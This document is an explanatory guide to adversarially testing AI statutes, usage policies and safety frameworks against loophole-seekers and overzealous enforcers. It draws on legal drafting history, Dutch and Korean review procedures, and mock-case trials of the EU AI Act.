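# How to test AI laws, usage policies and safety frameworks against loophole-seekers and overzealous enforcers

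## Loophole-seekers and overzealous enforcers: the two ways a rule is misread

Adversarial review is an attempt to find out, before anyone adopts a rule, how people could exploit or over-apply its text. AI rules come in three kinds: statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act; usage policies, in which AI companies set out what customers may do with their models; and safety frameworks, in which developers publish how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. People can misread any of these texts in two ways. A loophole-seeker is someone bound by the rule who looks for a way to read it, or to arrange their business, that complies with its words but defeats its purpose. An overzealous enforcer is an official, litigant or company reviewer who applies the words beyond their purpose. Loophole-seeking can leave a law on dangerous systems binding nobody, and overzealous enforcement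 can use the same law to stop a harmless homework helper.

### The reader in bad faith

Legal drafters have long worried about loophole-seekers, and their favourite statement of the worry comes from an English extradition case, *In re Castioni* (1891). The judges refused to hand over a man who had shot dead a member of a Swiss canton's council during an uprising in 1890, because they judged the killing a political act. Mr Justice Stephen, who had drafted legislation himself, criticised a definition of political crime that John Stuart Mill had proposed. He thought Mill was not used to the exactness that statutes need. Koh (1974), in *The Drafting of Statutes*, quotes his reasoning. Statutes may be easy to understand, but "people continually try to misunderstand" them, so the drafter should aim for "a degree of precision which a person reading in bad faith cannot misunderstand". Stephen added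 that it is better still if that person cannot even pretend to misunderstand.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a more dangerous opponent in *The Path of the Law* (1897). Holmes told his audience that to know what the law is, they should look at it as a "bad man" would, someone indifferent to right and wrong who wants to know only what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes was separating law from morals, not advising drafters, but his bad man is also useful for testing a draft. He can read a clause correctly, work out the penalty and the odds of getting caught, and act on the result. He has no reason to follow even a perfectly worded duty if nobody will enforce it, and a drafter who works only on the wording can miss this problem.

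A firm can try to escape a law's duties through avoidance, evasion or avoision. Avoidance is lawful: a firm that would owe heavy duties for selling a certain kind of AI system decides not to sell one. Evasion is unlawful: the firm sells the system and lies about it. Avoision falls between the two. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a study of how firms might sidestep the AI Act, counts conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and benefits the firm financially, for instance by costing less than compliance would. By the estimates the study cites, bringing a system into line with the Act can cost as much as €400,000, while fines run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm therefore has a financial reason to look for a reading of the Act that lets it avoid both.

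It can remain unclear for years whether conduct is avoision or evasion, until someone with the authority to decide rules on it. In an example that Yew and colleagues take from the security technologist Bruce Schneier, Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for the exemption, so what had looked like a loophole was a breach.

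### What precision costs

Keating (2019) argues in *On the Cult of Precision Underpinning Legalese* that drafters have taken Stephen's advice much too far. Keating separates precision, or exactness of expression, from accuracy, or how well the text matches what the people behind it intended. Someone who gives the time as 3 minutes and 23 seconds past four when it is five to four is precise but inaccurate.

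Keating's best example is *Arnold v Britton*, a British case about a 99-year lease. The tenant had to pay a share of the landlord's maintenance costs, set at £90 in the first year and rising by 10% a year, compounded. The charge passes a million pounds a year before the lease ends. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld the literal sum. The wording was exact enough to leave the judges very little room, even though the charge no longer reflected the costs it was supposed to cover. Precise drafting led to the kind of result an overzealous enforcer would reach, without anyone twisting the words.

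Keating's remedy is plain language, which he says has brought no observable rise in litigation. But plain language can also fail. *Are Clarity and Precision Compatible Aims in Legal Drafting?* (1998) describes an American insurer that simplified its home policies. The old text excluded damage from earth movement and listed examples, including volcanic eruption and mudflow. The new text excluded "earth movement" but dropped the list. After Mount St Helens erupted in 1980 and mudflows destroyed several homes, a court held that a jury would have to decide whether the policy covered the damage. The insurer would almost certainly have won under the old wording.

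### Vehicles in the park

No amount of care removes all doubt about what a rule covers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in a 1958 essay, using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The word "vehicle" has a settled core, and no honest reader disputes that it includes cars. Hart called the area around this core the penumbra, where ordinary usage doesn't settle whether the word applies, as with roller skates, bicycles and toy cars. Sales (2019), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, similarly argues that an agreed method of interpreting statutes reduces doubt but doesn't eliminate it, and that somebody eventually has to exercise judgment.

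Both kinds of misreading are easy in the penumbra, where it is unclear what counts as a vehicle. A man riding a motorised skateboard at 40 kilometres an hour can insist that it is not a vehicle, and a park warden can fine a child for pedalling a toy car. Cases in the core can be misread too. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart the same year, imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it threatens neither the quiet of the park nor anyone's safety.

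A rule is over-inclusive when it catches cases that its makers had no reason to catch, such as Fuller's truck. The same rule can also be under-inclusive, which means it misses cases they meant to catch. If the purpose of the park rule is quiet, for example, it misses a man with a petrol generator.

*Are Clarity and Precision Compatible Aims in Legal Drafting?* describes a real clause of this sort in Singapore's Railways Act of 1905, which set a fine of up to fifty dollars for opening a crossing gate, or driving cattle across the line, while a train was "in sight". In thick fog, a farmer who could hear the train but not see it was free to cross. On a long straight track on a clear day, walking a dog over the rails was an offence even if the train was miles away. Worse, someone already on the crossing when a train came into view could not lawfully open the far gate to get off.

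The article's proposed repair forbids people to obstruct the line when they "should reasonably be aware" that a train is approaching. This gives sensible results for both the fog and the distant train, and the article notes the irony that looser wording has made the clause more accurate. However, the redraft relies on a magistrate to decide what is reasonable and to interpret a second loose word it adds, "improperly".

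### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call the change at the railway gate a move from a rule to a standard. "In sight" is a precise rule that an observer can check on the spot, while "reasonably" sets a broad standard. In a 1992 article on the economics of choosing between the two, Louis Kaplow distinguished them by timing, with lawmakers deciding what a rule requires before people act and judges deciding what a standard requires afterwards.

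AI law contains both rules and standards. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This kind of trigger, called a compute threshold, is close to a pure rule. A duty to take "reasonable care" against catastrophic harm would be a standard.

With a precise rule, a loophole-seeker knows exactly where to stop. If a rule applies only above a compute threshold, a developer can train a model just under it, and Yew and colleagues note that other researchers already regard such thresholds as a measure firms can game. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends vagueness because it keeps people from calibrating their conduct to the edge of what is forbidden, and nobody should be encouraged to ask how close they may come to crimes like fraud or rape.

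The same vagueness also helps overzealous enforcers. American courts have struck down local bans on "loitering" because citizens could not tell what the bans covered and because police could abuse them. The choice between a rule and a standard depends a good deal on whom the drafter has more reason to distrust, since a standard requires trust in whoever applies it, while a rule requires the drafter to have foreseen the cases.

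### Moving the line

In a hypothetical country, 100 AI systems are in use, 20 harmful and 80 harmless. Legislators want to require a license for the harmful ones, and they decide which systems need one by size, measured by training compute. A high threshold makes the definition narrow, so it covers 12 harmful systems and 4 harmless ones. A low threshold makes it wide, so it covers 19 harmful systems and 40 harmless ones.

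| Definition | Harmful systems missed | Harmless systems caught or scared off |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (high size threshold) | 8 | 4 |
| Wide (low size threshold) | 1 | 40 |
| Different criterion (what the system decides) | 3 | 3 |
| Narrow, after both kinds of misreading | 13 | 14 |

The wide definition catches 7 more harmful systems than the narrow one, but also 36 more harmless ones, or roughly five harmless systems for each harmful one. The wide definition is better if missing a harmful system does more than about five times the damage of requiring a needless licence. If it does less, the narrow definition is better. Any threshold in between involves the same trade-off, because lowering it can reduce the misses only by risking catching more harmless systems.

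To reduce both errors, the legislators have to base the definition on something else. Suppose harm depends mostly on whether a system makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and a definition based on this covers 17 harmful systems and 3 harmless ones. It covers more harmful systems and fewer harmless ones than the narrow definition. Compared with the wide definition, it misses two more harmful systems but covers 37 fewer harmless ones.

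The last row of the table adds the misreaders. Suppose the legislators pass the narrow definition. The developers of five harmful systems retrain them to be slightly smaller, just under the threshold, and they do the same damage as before. Lawyers at firms with ten harmless systems near the threshold advise withdrawing them to be safe. This is over-compliance, giving up lawful conduct to stay clear of a rule. Misses rise from 8 to 13 and harmless casualties from 4 to 14, although the wording of the law is unchanged. A drafter who had tested the definition only against the systems already in use would not have predicted either increase.

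### Who holds the pen

How much room each misreader has depends on who controls the text, and on this the three kinds of AI rule differ sharply.

| | Statute | Usage policy | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Government drafters and legislators | The AI company | The AI developer |
| Who interprets it | Regulators at first, courts in the end | The company's reviewers and automated filters | The developer's own staff |
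| Who enforces it | Regulators, prosecutors, sometimes private litigants | The company, by blocking requests or closing accounts | The developer's management, unless a law adds penalties |
| Who amends it | The legislature, usually slowly | The company, when it chooses | The developer, when it chooses |

*When laws become too complex* (2013), from Britain's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, compares what different groups want from legislation. Ministers want bills that pass quickly with few amendments. Judges want clear aims, and provisions flexible enough for unforeseen cases. The public wants law that is simple and easy to comply with. A drafter who gives judges that flexibility may well leave a small business unsure of what it has to do.

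The likely loophole-seeker under a usage policy is a customer, and the enforcer also wrote the policy. Bishop Hoadly told George I in a 1717 sermon, quoted in *The “Objective” Approach to Statutory Construction*, that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is "truly the lawgiver". Similarly, when a reviewer closes a customer's account, the reviewer's reading of the policy decides the outcome, even if the writers meant something else.

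A safety framework is the most unusual case, because the developer it binds also wrote it, interprets it and can amend it. A developer in a hurry to release a model has a strong incentive to read its own commitments narrowly, and there may be no judge to correct that reading.

### From hacking computers to hacking law

Security engineers attack their own systems to find flaws before an outsider does, a practice called red-teaming. Schneier applied the idea to law, most fully in *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), which defines a hack as a use of a system that its rules allow but its designers never intended. As Yew and colleagues summarise the comparison, a loophole in a legal code resembles a vulnerability in computer code, and the tax lawyers and accountants who hunt for loopholes resemble "black-hat" hackers, who look for flaws to exploit.

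Testing a law for loopholes is only loosely like testing software for exploits. A loophole, unlike an exploit, works only if a court accepts the reading, and in Japan's whaling case the court did not. A software company can often ship a patch within days, while a legislature may need years to amend a law. Attackers also mostly look for what a system wrongly allows and pay less attention to what it wrongly blocks. Writers on AI law have still adopted the approach. Neil Chilson has called for legislation to be red-teamed, and Yew and colleagues have built a taxonomy of the avoision (conduct on the border between legal avoidance and illegal evasion) that the AI Act might invite.

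## Checks that governments already run on draft laws

Governments looked for faults in draft laws long before anyone called it red-teaming. Most of their checks are ordinary steps in lawmaking, and the people who run them would not call themselves adversaries. A few checks, however, assume that somebody will try to abuse the text. The Dutch government and the European Commission run such checks, as do 13 countries, including Albania and South Korea, that screen laws for corruption risks.

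### Drafting offices

The lawyer who has to turn a policy into clauses is usually the first person to read it with suspicion. In Britain, a department sends written instructions to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, whose lawyers reply with questions as well as a draft. The Office of the Legislative Counsel does similar work for members of the US House of Representatives, though a member can introduce a bill without its help. A drafter told to "license powerful AI systems" might ask how to measure power, or who needs the licence when a customer retrains a system that someone else built. Such questions can expose loopholes or room for overzealous enforcement, because the drafter has to settle what each word covers.

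Drafters have limited authority, however. Teri Cherkewich, who drafts bills for the government of Yukon in Canada, discusses the problem in *The Loophole* (2016), the journal of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel. Voters entrust lawmaking to a legislature, ministers and their departments decide the policy, and the drafter puts it into legal language. If the department's instructions are incomplete, a drafter who fills the gaps is making policy without a mandate, but leaving them open results in a vague law. Cherkewich thinks the drafter's duty is heavier in small governments, which are short of staff and whose legislatures examine bills less closely.

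Drafters also notice duties that nobody will be able to enforce, which Holmes's "bad man" would ignore. John Mark Keyes, editor of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's journal *The Loophole*, wrote there in 2012 that drafters are all too often the only people who see the gap between what a law promises and what it delivers. Little public evidence shows how many faults drafters catch, because they advise in confidence and the bad clauses they stop are never published.

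### Letting outsiders read the draft

Pre-legislative scrutiny puts a draft law before readers who are independent of the minister. The British government publishes some bills in draft, and a parliamentary committee takes evidence on the text before ministers formally introduce it. At that stage ministers can still change a clause without suffering a public defeat.

The UK's draft Online Safety Bill of May 2021 shows what parliamentary scrutiny of a draft can catch. The bill gave large platforms duties over content that was legal but harmful to adults, and critics feared that platforms would delete lawful speech to be safe. In December 2021, a joint committee of both Houses recommended that ministers drop the clause. Ministers kept a version of it in the bill they introduced the following March, and removed it only in November 2022, almost a year after the committee's recommendation. Ministers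 also choose which bills to publish in draft, and they rarely choose urgent ones.

In the United States, federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments from anyone, and respond to the significant ones before issuing the final text. This check is better at finding overreach than loopholes, because companies will explain at length how a rule could stop harmless products but have good reason to keep quiet about a way around it. In a 2006 study of more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies changed rules to suit business commenters but not other kinds.

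California's privacy regulator, which runs a similar procedure, narrowed its rules on automated decisions after receiving comments in 2025. The earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which could have included much ordinary office software. The final rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. This change protects office software, but it also gives firms a reason to add a person who simply approves whatever an automated process produces. The regulator anticipated this and required that the person know how to interpret the output and have authority to change the decision.

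### Powers that ministers keep for later

The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines the powers that a bill would give ministers to make law later. When a bill reaches the Lords, the government sends the committee a memorandum listing each of these powers, and the committee reports while peers can still amend the text. It looks for Henry VIII clauses, which let ministers amend or repeal Acts of Parliament with less scrutiny than a new Act would get. It also looks for skeleton bills, which the Hansard Society, a British research charity, describes as containing powers rather than policy.

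This scrutiny mainly addresses the overzealous enforcer, because an official who can rewrite a definition can overreach without misreading it. The committee will not find loopholes in wording that Parliament has already settled. Its advice to narrow a broad power can also make loopholes harder to close, since a minister with that power can respond to a new way around the law in weeks.

AI bills invite broad powers because the technology changes so quickly. In *The Legislative Process*, the UK Parliament's Lords Constitution Committee argues that ministers cannot rely on general claims about flexibility or "future-proofing" to justify a skeleton bill. The committee found it hard to imagine any circumstances in which such a bill would be acceptable.

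Governments don't always follow committees' advice. The New Law Journal's *Delegated powers under scrutiny* (2018) reports that the same committee concluded that ministers decide whether to seek a power based on whether Parliament will accept it, "rather than any point of principle". Legal Futures' *Peers question government's approach to Civil Liability Bill* reports that the government largely rejected the delegated-powers committee's advice on a bill about injury claims. The committee can evidently identify excessive powers, but it can't remove them. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 6th January 2022* (2022) records a debate in which peers were still complaining about skeleton bills.

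### The Dutch test and the Table of Eleven

Dutch ministries must submit a draft law to the agencies that will enforce it. Under the *Handleiding uitvoerbaarheid en handhaafbaarheid (U&H)* (2018), a handbook from KCBR, the government's centre for policy and regulation, officials check whether the definitions are clear and well bounded for both the people under supervision and the supervisors. They assess what opportunities for fraud the draft offers, how likely people are to use them, and how much damage would follow. They must also consider whether they expect avoidance or improper use, and whether inspectors have enough powers. The ministry reports the agencies' comments in the bill's explanatory memorandum, with reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The Ministry of Justice reviews the result before the cabinet discusses the bill.

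The question about definitions can catch both misreadings. The questions about fraud and avoidance are for loophole-seekers, and the Dutch have an unusually worked-out theory of why people break rules. The Ministerie van Justitie's *De 'Tafel van elf', een veelzijdig instrument* (2004) describes the Table of Eleven, a list of factors that grew out of a 1994 study of how to monitor compliance. Five of them explain why people might comply without any enforcement:

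- whether they know and understand the rule
- what they gain and lose by obeying it
- whether they find it reasonable
- how far they generally respect the government's authority
- whether colleagues, competitors, auditors or neighbours would disapprove of a breach.

The other six concern enforcement. Four are the chances that someone reports a breach, that an inspector visits, that the inspector detects the breach and that a penalty follows. The remaining two are how well inspectors choose their targets and how severe the penalty is. The chances that matter are the ones people perceive, so if people underestimate how often inspectors visit, the ministry recommends publicising the real figure.

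To use the table, officials choose one group of people and the breaches that would defeat the law's purpose if they became common, then work through the factors. They cannot assume that people will obey a clear rule. The ministry warns that people who know a rule well may also know better how to get round it, and gives tax and subsidies as examples. An AI developer could likewise use its knowledge of a compute threshold to train a model just under it. The table does not account for over-compliance, so a firm that withdraws a lawful product out of fear would appear to have an excellent compliance record.

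The agencies tend to find bills workable on certain conditions, which can be severe, so anyone who reads only the headline verdict will miss most of what a test found. One test, Officiële bekendmakingen's *Implementatiewet registratie uiteindelijk belanghebbenden van trusts en soortgelijke juridische constructies*, concerned a register of the people behind trusts. The testers called the bill workable if ministers accepted that there would probably be very little enforcement. The Dutch digital-infrastructure regulator, RDI, found a cybersecurity bill workable, enforceable and fraud-resistant provided the government dealt with a list of concerns.

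The tests also vary in quality. Members of the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2018) discussed significant differences in how tests were done and raised the idea of a "test of the test", a list of signs that a ministry had seriously considered how its bill would work in practice.

### Proofing laws against fraud and corruption

The European Commission has had a policy of fraud-proofing its own proposals since 2001. Its anti-fraud office, OLAF, reads drafts before the Commission adopts them and looks for weak controls, such as a subsidy that nobody audits. OLAF looks only for loopholes that people could use to cheat the EU budget. Most of the AI Act falls outside this check, because a company that dodges a safety duty costs the budget nothing.

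Corruption-proofing is a broader check, in which reviewers read a law, usually in draft, for features that would make bribery or abuse of office easier. Tilman Hoppe, a German lawyer, compared the national systems in the Regional Cooperation Council's *Comparative Study Methodology on Anti corruption Assessment of Laws* (2015). Moldova and Lithuania passed the first laws on the practice in 2001 and 2002.

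Hoppe sorts the faults into ambiguity and "prevention gaps", which are missing safeguards such as deadlines, oversight or judicial review. In one example, a country's constitution gives political refugees a right to asylum, but a decree says the agency "may" grant it to those who meet the conditions. Officials could read "may" as leaving the choice to them and demand a bribe to grant asylum. Hoppe would replace "may" with "must". Corrupt and overzealous officials both need wording that lets them decide as they please, so a search for openings for one will often find openings for the other.

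Lithuania's anti-corruption agency reviews draft laws, and its assessment must appear on parliament's website with a link to the bill, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption Proofing Legal Norms* (2023). Moldova also has a specialised agency, and civic groups there have developed their own review method. In South Korea, ministries fill in a checklist on their own drafts before sending them to the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, which normally has 30 days to respond.

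Korea has the best published figures. Between 2006 and 2010 the commission received 5,534 bills and found corruption risks in 1,024 of them, almost one in five. Its director of assessments said that 92% of its suggestions on draft bills were accepted. Armenia's reviewers screened between 1,500 and 1,700 legal acts in the first nine months of 2011 and found risks in only 10 to 15. Armenian drafting is unlikely to have been that much cleaner. Corruption-proofing was the main task of eight experts, so each would have had to review about one act every working day.

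A high acceptance rate shows that ministries changed their drafts, but it doesn't show that corruption fell. The changes can also backfire. Hoppe imagines a reviewer who objects that a single prosecutor can close an investigation and recommends that a supervisor co-sign the decision. The suspect may then have two people to bribe. No country in the study requires its legislature to follow the recommendations.

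### A Korean checklist and a European clause

Korea's checklist is short enough to apply to a real AI clause. A presidential decree requires the Korean commission to consider eight questions and a catch-all about other risks. The table applies them to Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, which set a compute threshold of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue for an exception.

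| Question in the Korean decree | Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Is there room to misuse discretion? | Yes. To designate a model, the Commission considers seven criteria, including its size and number of users, but the Act gives them no weights. |
| Are the criteria and procedure clear and unbiased? | Partly. The compute figure is clear. Whether a smaller model has an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced ones is a matter of judgment. |
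| Does anything control misuse? | Yes, though mostly afterwards. A scientific panel can raise an alert, but the Commission can act without one. A developer can go to court, or ask for a reassessment after six months. |
| Are any provisions hard to comply with? | Somewhat. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will, so they need to forecast their training runs. |
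| Are the penalties appropriate? | Probably. Under a separate article, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |
| Could someone get preferential treatment? | Yes. The Commission can accept one developer's case for an exception and reject a similar one. |
| Can people take part and get information? | Partly. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but these articles do not require it to publish the exceptions it grants. |
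| Can people predict the steps, timing and outcome? | Not fully. The articles set no deadline for ruling on an exception, and the Commission can amend the threshold. |

Two findings here don't depend on anyone suspecting a bribe. The most useful one comes from the sixth and seventh answers together. If the Commission grants an exception, the model stays off the list, so a rival with a similar model may never learn of the precedent. The last answer would also interest the Lords committee, since a power to amend the threshold closely resembles a Henry VIII clause.

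But a reviewer could answer all eight questions without noticing that a developer could stop training just below 10^25. The decree mostly covers how officials treat the public, and none of its questions covers how companies might rearrange their affairs. The Dutch question about avoidance would catch that case. An anti-corruption lawyer also cannot easily judge whether 10^25 is the right number, and the Regional Cooperation Council's study acknowledges this limitation for any highly specialised law.

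### When the text changes faster than the checks

The same two articles also show how a clause can bypass the checks. The Commission published its original proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 with an impact assessment (an estimate of costs and benefits), but the proposal had no rules on general-purpose models. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states settled the compute threshold in late 2023, so any test of the Commission's draft would have missed it.

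National checks did not fill the gap. The Dutch handbook exempts rules that follow directly from international obligations, so Dutch agencies test the national law that implements the AI Act but not the Act itself. The handbook also exempts bills from individual members of parliament. Ministries only "sometimes" need to repeat the test after major amendments.

The Netherlands' financial markets regulator, AFM, ran such a test in 2026, while the EU was hurriedly amending the Act. The Commission had proposed the changes in its digital omnibus package in November 2025, nine months before the duties on high-risk systems were due to apply. Dutch ministers asked AFM to assess the implementing bill on 28 April 2026. When AFM replied on 11 June with its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), it had only a provisional deal on the omnibus to work from. The deal moved the high-risk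 duties to December 2027. AFM could not properly estimate the effect of the duty to train staff in AI, because negotiators were still discussing it.

AFM called the bill workable, with conditions. It had budgeted for four full-time staff to supervise about 6,600 licensed firms, plus some 340 banks, insurers and pension funds on certain points. It now thought four was too few but could not yet say how many it needed. It would also share the work with the Dutch central bank, and warned that the two must not disagree about whether a system falls under the Act or counts as high-risk. Hoppe's checklist lists this fault as "split competencies". The wider Dutch plan splits supervision further. Members of parliament from the D66 party noted, in questions published by 1848, that the cabinet wanted ten market surveillance authorities.

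Firms and regulators may well disagree about which systems the AI Act covers. The Dutch data protection authority has found that organisations often mislabel AI systems as just algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). Some of that is probably honest confusion, but a loophole-seeker would use the same label. The Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM) based its test on the Act's current definition of AI, so it did not examine whether firms could use the definition to avoid the Act.

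Its most awkward finding was that AFM could not yet enforce the Act's bans on practices such as manipulative AI. The bans had applied since February 2025, but the Netherlands first had to formally appoint AFM, and in June 2026 the law that would do so was still a draft. Hoppe's checklist covers a similar fault under "delayed setting-up", and he recommends naming an interim authority in the law. The draft also gave AFM no power to publish warnings or penalties, so even after its appointment it could not tell the public which firms had broken the rules.

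## Setting up an adversarial review: roles, mock cases and ranking

The best time to hold an adversarial review is when the draft is complete but nobody has yet defended it in public. Testers can only argue about policy until the definitions, duties and penalties are written as clauses, and once a minister or chief executive has announced the text, every change looks like a retreat.

One round is rarely enough because drafts keep changing. The AI Act's compute threshold, for example, was added late. Organisers can keep the cases from the first round and rerun them after each major amendment, much as programmers rerun old tests after changing their code.

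### Who takes part

Drafters know what they meant and tend to read it into the words, so they should not be the only testers. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) describes an online questionnaire that helped staff at a very large company work out which of the AI Act's risk levels applied to their systems. Two legal experts had checked the questions, but several of the first 11 users misread the one about banned practices. The question was about a system's intended use, but these users considered how somebody might misuse it, and often put their system in the wrong class.

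The testers also need different kinds of expertise. When a mixed team sorted AI products under the 2021 draft of the AI Act, the computer scientists and the legal scholar spotted different high-risk cases, according to *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023). Drafters can still help by writing down in advance how they want each case decided.

### Seven people to impersonate

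Suppose a draft law reads: "Nobody may use an AI system without a licence if it makes or substantially assists a decision about who gets a job, a loan or a home. Systems used for research need no licence." The organiser gives each tester a role and something to gain.

| Role | What they want | What they might do with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated firm | To avoid the cost of a licence | Call its first year of live lending a research trial |
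| The firm's auditor | A fee and no blame | Approve a log of human checks without asking whether anyone ever overruled the system |
| Rival | Trouble for a competitor | Report the competitor's interview calendar for "assisting" hiring |
| Disgruntled employee | Revenge, or a hearing | Leak emails showing that the "research" label was a pretence |
| Ambitious prosecutor | A famous conviction | Charge a bank manager over a spreadsheet formula |
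| Official hostile to the technology | Fewer AI systems | Keep asking for documents and never decide on the licence |
| Cautious compliance lawyer | No risk at all | Withdraw a free tool that helps people write CVs |

Opponents of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, warned of prosecutors much like this one. The employee role is useful because the tester playing it has to work out what evidence of a breach would exist and who would see it.

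Each tester should submit a specific move, with the words it relies on, the steps, the cost and the likely response. People struggle to think of abuses without a motive to work from. In a trial of the draft AI Act, a participant from the translation company Translated said that imagining misuse left "a high chance of focusing on the wrong" kinds.

### Mock cases, step by step

Role-players look for the worst reading of a clause. Mock cases, which are invented sets of facts, show whether honest readers agree on what the clause means.

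1. List every phrase that could decide whether the clause applies.
2. Write several cases for each phrase. The researchers behind *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) wrote six, each aimed at a different branch of the Act. They included a tool that ranks job candidates, a spam filter and a system built only for scientific research.
3. Mix easy cases with borderline ones, and include pairs that differ in a single fact.
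4. Have the drafters record the answers they intend, and keep these from the testers.
5. Ask two panels to sort the cases separately into "covered" and "not covered", noting which words decided each one and which facts were missing.

AI models can serve as extra panels, though they disagree with one another too.

The note about missing facts matters because reviewers may disagree for reasons other than the wording. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts classified an open-source segmentation tool from its documentation. Three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell. Two of them commented that the documentation alone did not support the rule behind the high-risk label.

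### Measuring agreement

Suppose two panels sort 40 cases under the licensing clause.

| | Panel B: covered | Panel B: not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel A: covered** | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| **Panel A: not covered** | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| **Total** | 21 | 19 | 40 |

The panels agree on 30 of the 40 cases, or 0.75. That sounds respectable, but they would often agree by luck. Each panel said "covered" in 21 cases, a share of 0.525. If they had handed out those answers at random, they would have agreed in 0.525 × 0.525 + 0.475 × 0.475 of the cases, or about 0.50. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the panels filled:

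(0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

For comparison, four raters who sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) scored 0.69 on a version of kappa for larger groups. The study's threshold for "substantial" agreement is 0.61, and the licensing clause falls below it.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every case has the same answer. Suppose two panels both said "covered" in 36 of 40 cases and disagreed on the other four, with each panel saying "covered" in two of them. They would agree 90% of the time, yet kappa would be slightly below zero. Organisers should therefore include plenty of both covered and uncovered cases.

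The ten splits are more useful than the score. The organiser sorts all 40 cases by the phrase that decided them:

| Deciding phrase | Cases | Splits |
|---|---|---|
| "substantially assists" | 8 | 7 |
| "research" | 12 | 2 |
| Anything else | 20 | 1 |

The main fault is in "substantially assists", which split the panels in seven cases. In one of them, a recruiter reads every CV, but in the order that the software ranked them. Panel A said "covered" and panel B "not covered" in four of the seven cases, and they swapped sides in the other three. This suggests that neither panel found a stable meaning in the phrase. If panel A had said "covered" in all seven, the drafters could choose between two consistent readings. The two splits over "research" may only need another fact, such as whether the bank lent real money.

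Agreement doesn't prove that a clause is right, so the drafters record their answers first. In *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) had 361 people recruited online sort real AI systems under four draft classification schemes. Under one scheme, 76% rated the autonomy of a tool that predicts drug interactions as "medium", but experts had rated it "low".

Aiken's experiment also shows how to test rival wordings. One scheme graded autonomy from "high" to "none", and another used the labels "action", "decision" and "perception". People matched the experts on 60% of answers with the descriptive labels and 43% with the grades. The labels don't explain the whole difference, because Aiken had also shortened the definitions and added a summary table, and the graded scheme also did better with the table.

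### Trials of the draft AI Act

Several groups tested the AI Act before it became binding. Open Loop, a programme supported by Meta, ran one of the bigger trials in June and July 2022 with Estonian ministries and Malta's digital authority. Andrade and Zarra (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence Act* that 62 people from 53 companies spent three weeks answering questions and discussing invented scenarios online. Most of the companies had fewer than 50 employees.

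Participants found the definitions of "provider" and "user" clear, but 45% disagreed that the two are always distinct in practice. In one scenario, a retailer hires a consultancy to build a hiring model, a third firm supplies the training data, and the model turns out to be biased against women. Participants variously blamed all three, and a loophole-seeker in any of those firms could use that confusion to blame the others.

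They also thought it unrealistic to require data sets to be "complete" and free of errors, a duty that would have let an overzealous enforcer find a breach almost anywhere. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". The trial deserves little credit for the change, because the European Parliament had already proposed softer wording, which the participants welcomed.

Meta helped design the trial, and the Act would bind both Meta and many of the participants. The companies were offered talks with Meta's AI researchers, and some that joined the second phase got advertising credits. Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that relying only on AI companies may have biased the answers. The companies, like firms that comment on draft regulations, had little reason to reveal loopholes. Much of the evidence was also opinion. For example, 77% said they could describe their system's "intended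 purpose" as the draft defined it, which is a weaker test than having them describe it and checking the result.

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) came closer to a proper mock-case test. The German initiative took 106 AI systems from a library it had built in a project funded by the economics ministry, and sorted them under the drafts then in negotiation. It judged 19 high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited. It could not place the other 42, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

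appliedAI traced the unclear cases to particular phrases. One was "safety component", which can make a system high-risk. Software that predicts when a machine will fail is often not part of the machine, and it was unclear whether it could still be a component. Negotiators kept the term, and Schnitzer and colleagues found that staff still struggled with it under the final Act. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems, with worked examples, only in May 2026, more than three years after appliedAI's warning.

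In July 2023, twelve teams competed in Switzerland to apply the European Parliament's version of the AI Act to real products, including delivery robots and a fraud-call blocker. The University of St.Gallen's *International experts test the new EU law on artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a jury of mostly lawyers and a prize of 100,000 Swiss francs, but does not name the funder. Dinneen, Batura and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating AI to ensure Fundamental Human Rights*, recall that developers could not tell how much logging was "appropriate to the intended purpose". A member of a winning team wrote in Ethical Reckoner's *ER 18* that the team thought one product, designed to nudge its users, might be prohibited, but then decided it was low-risk.

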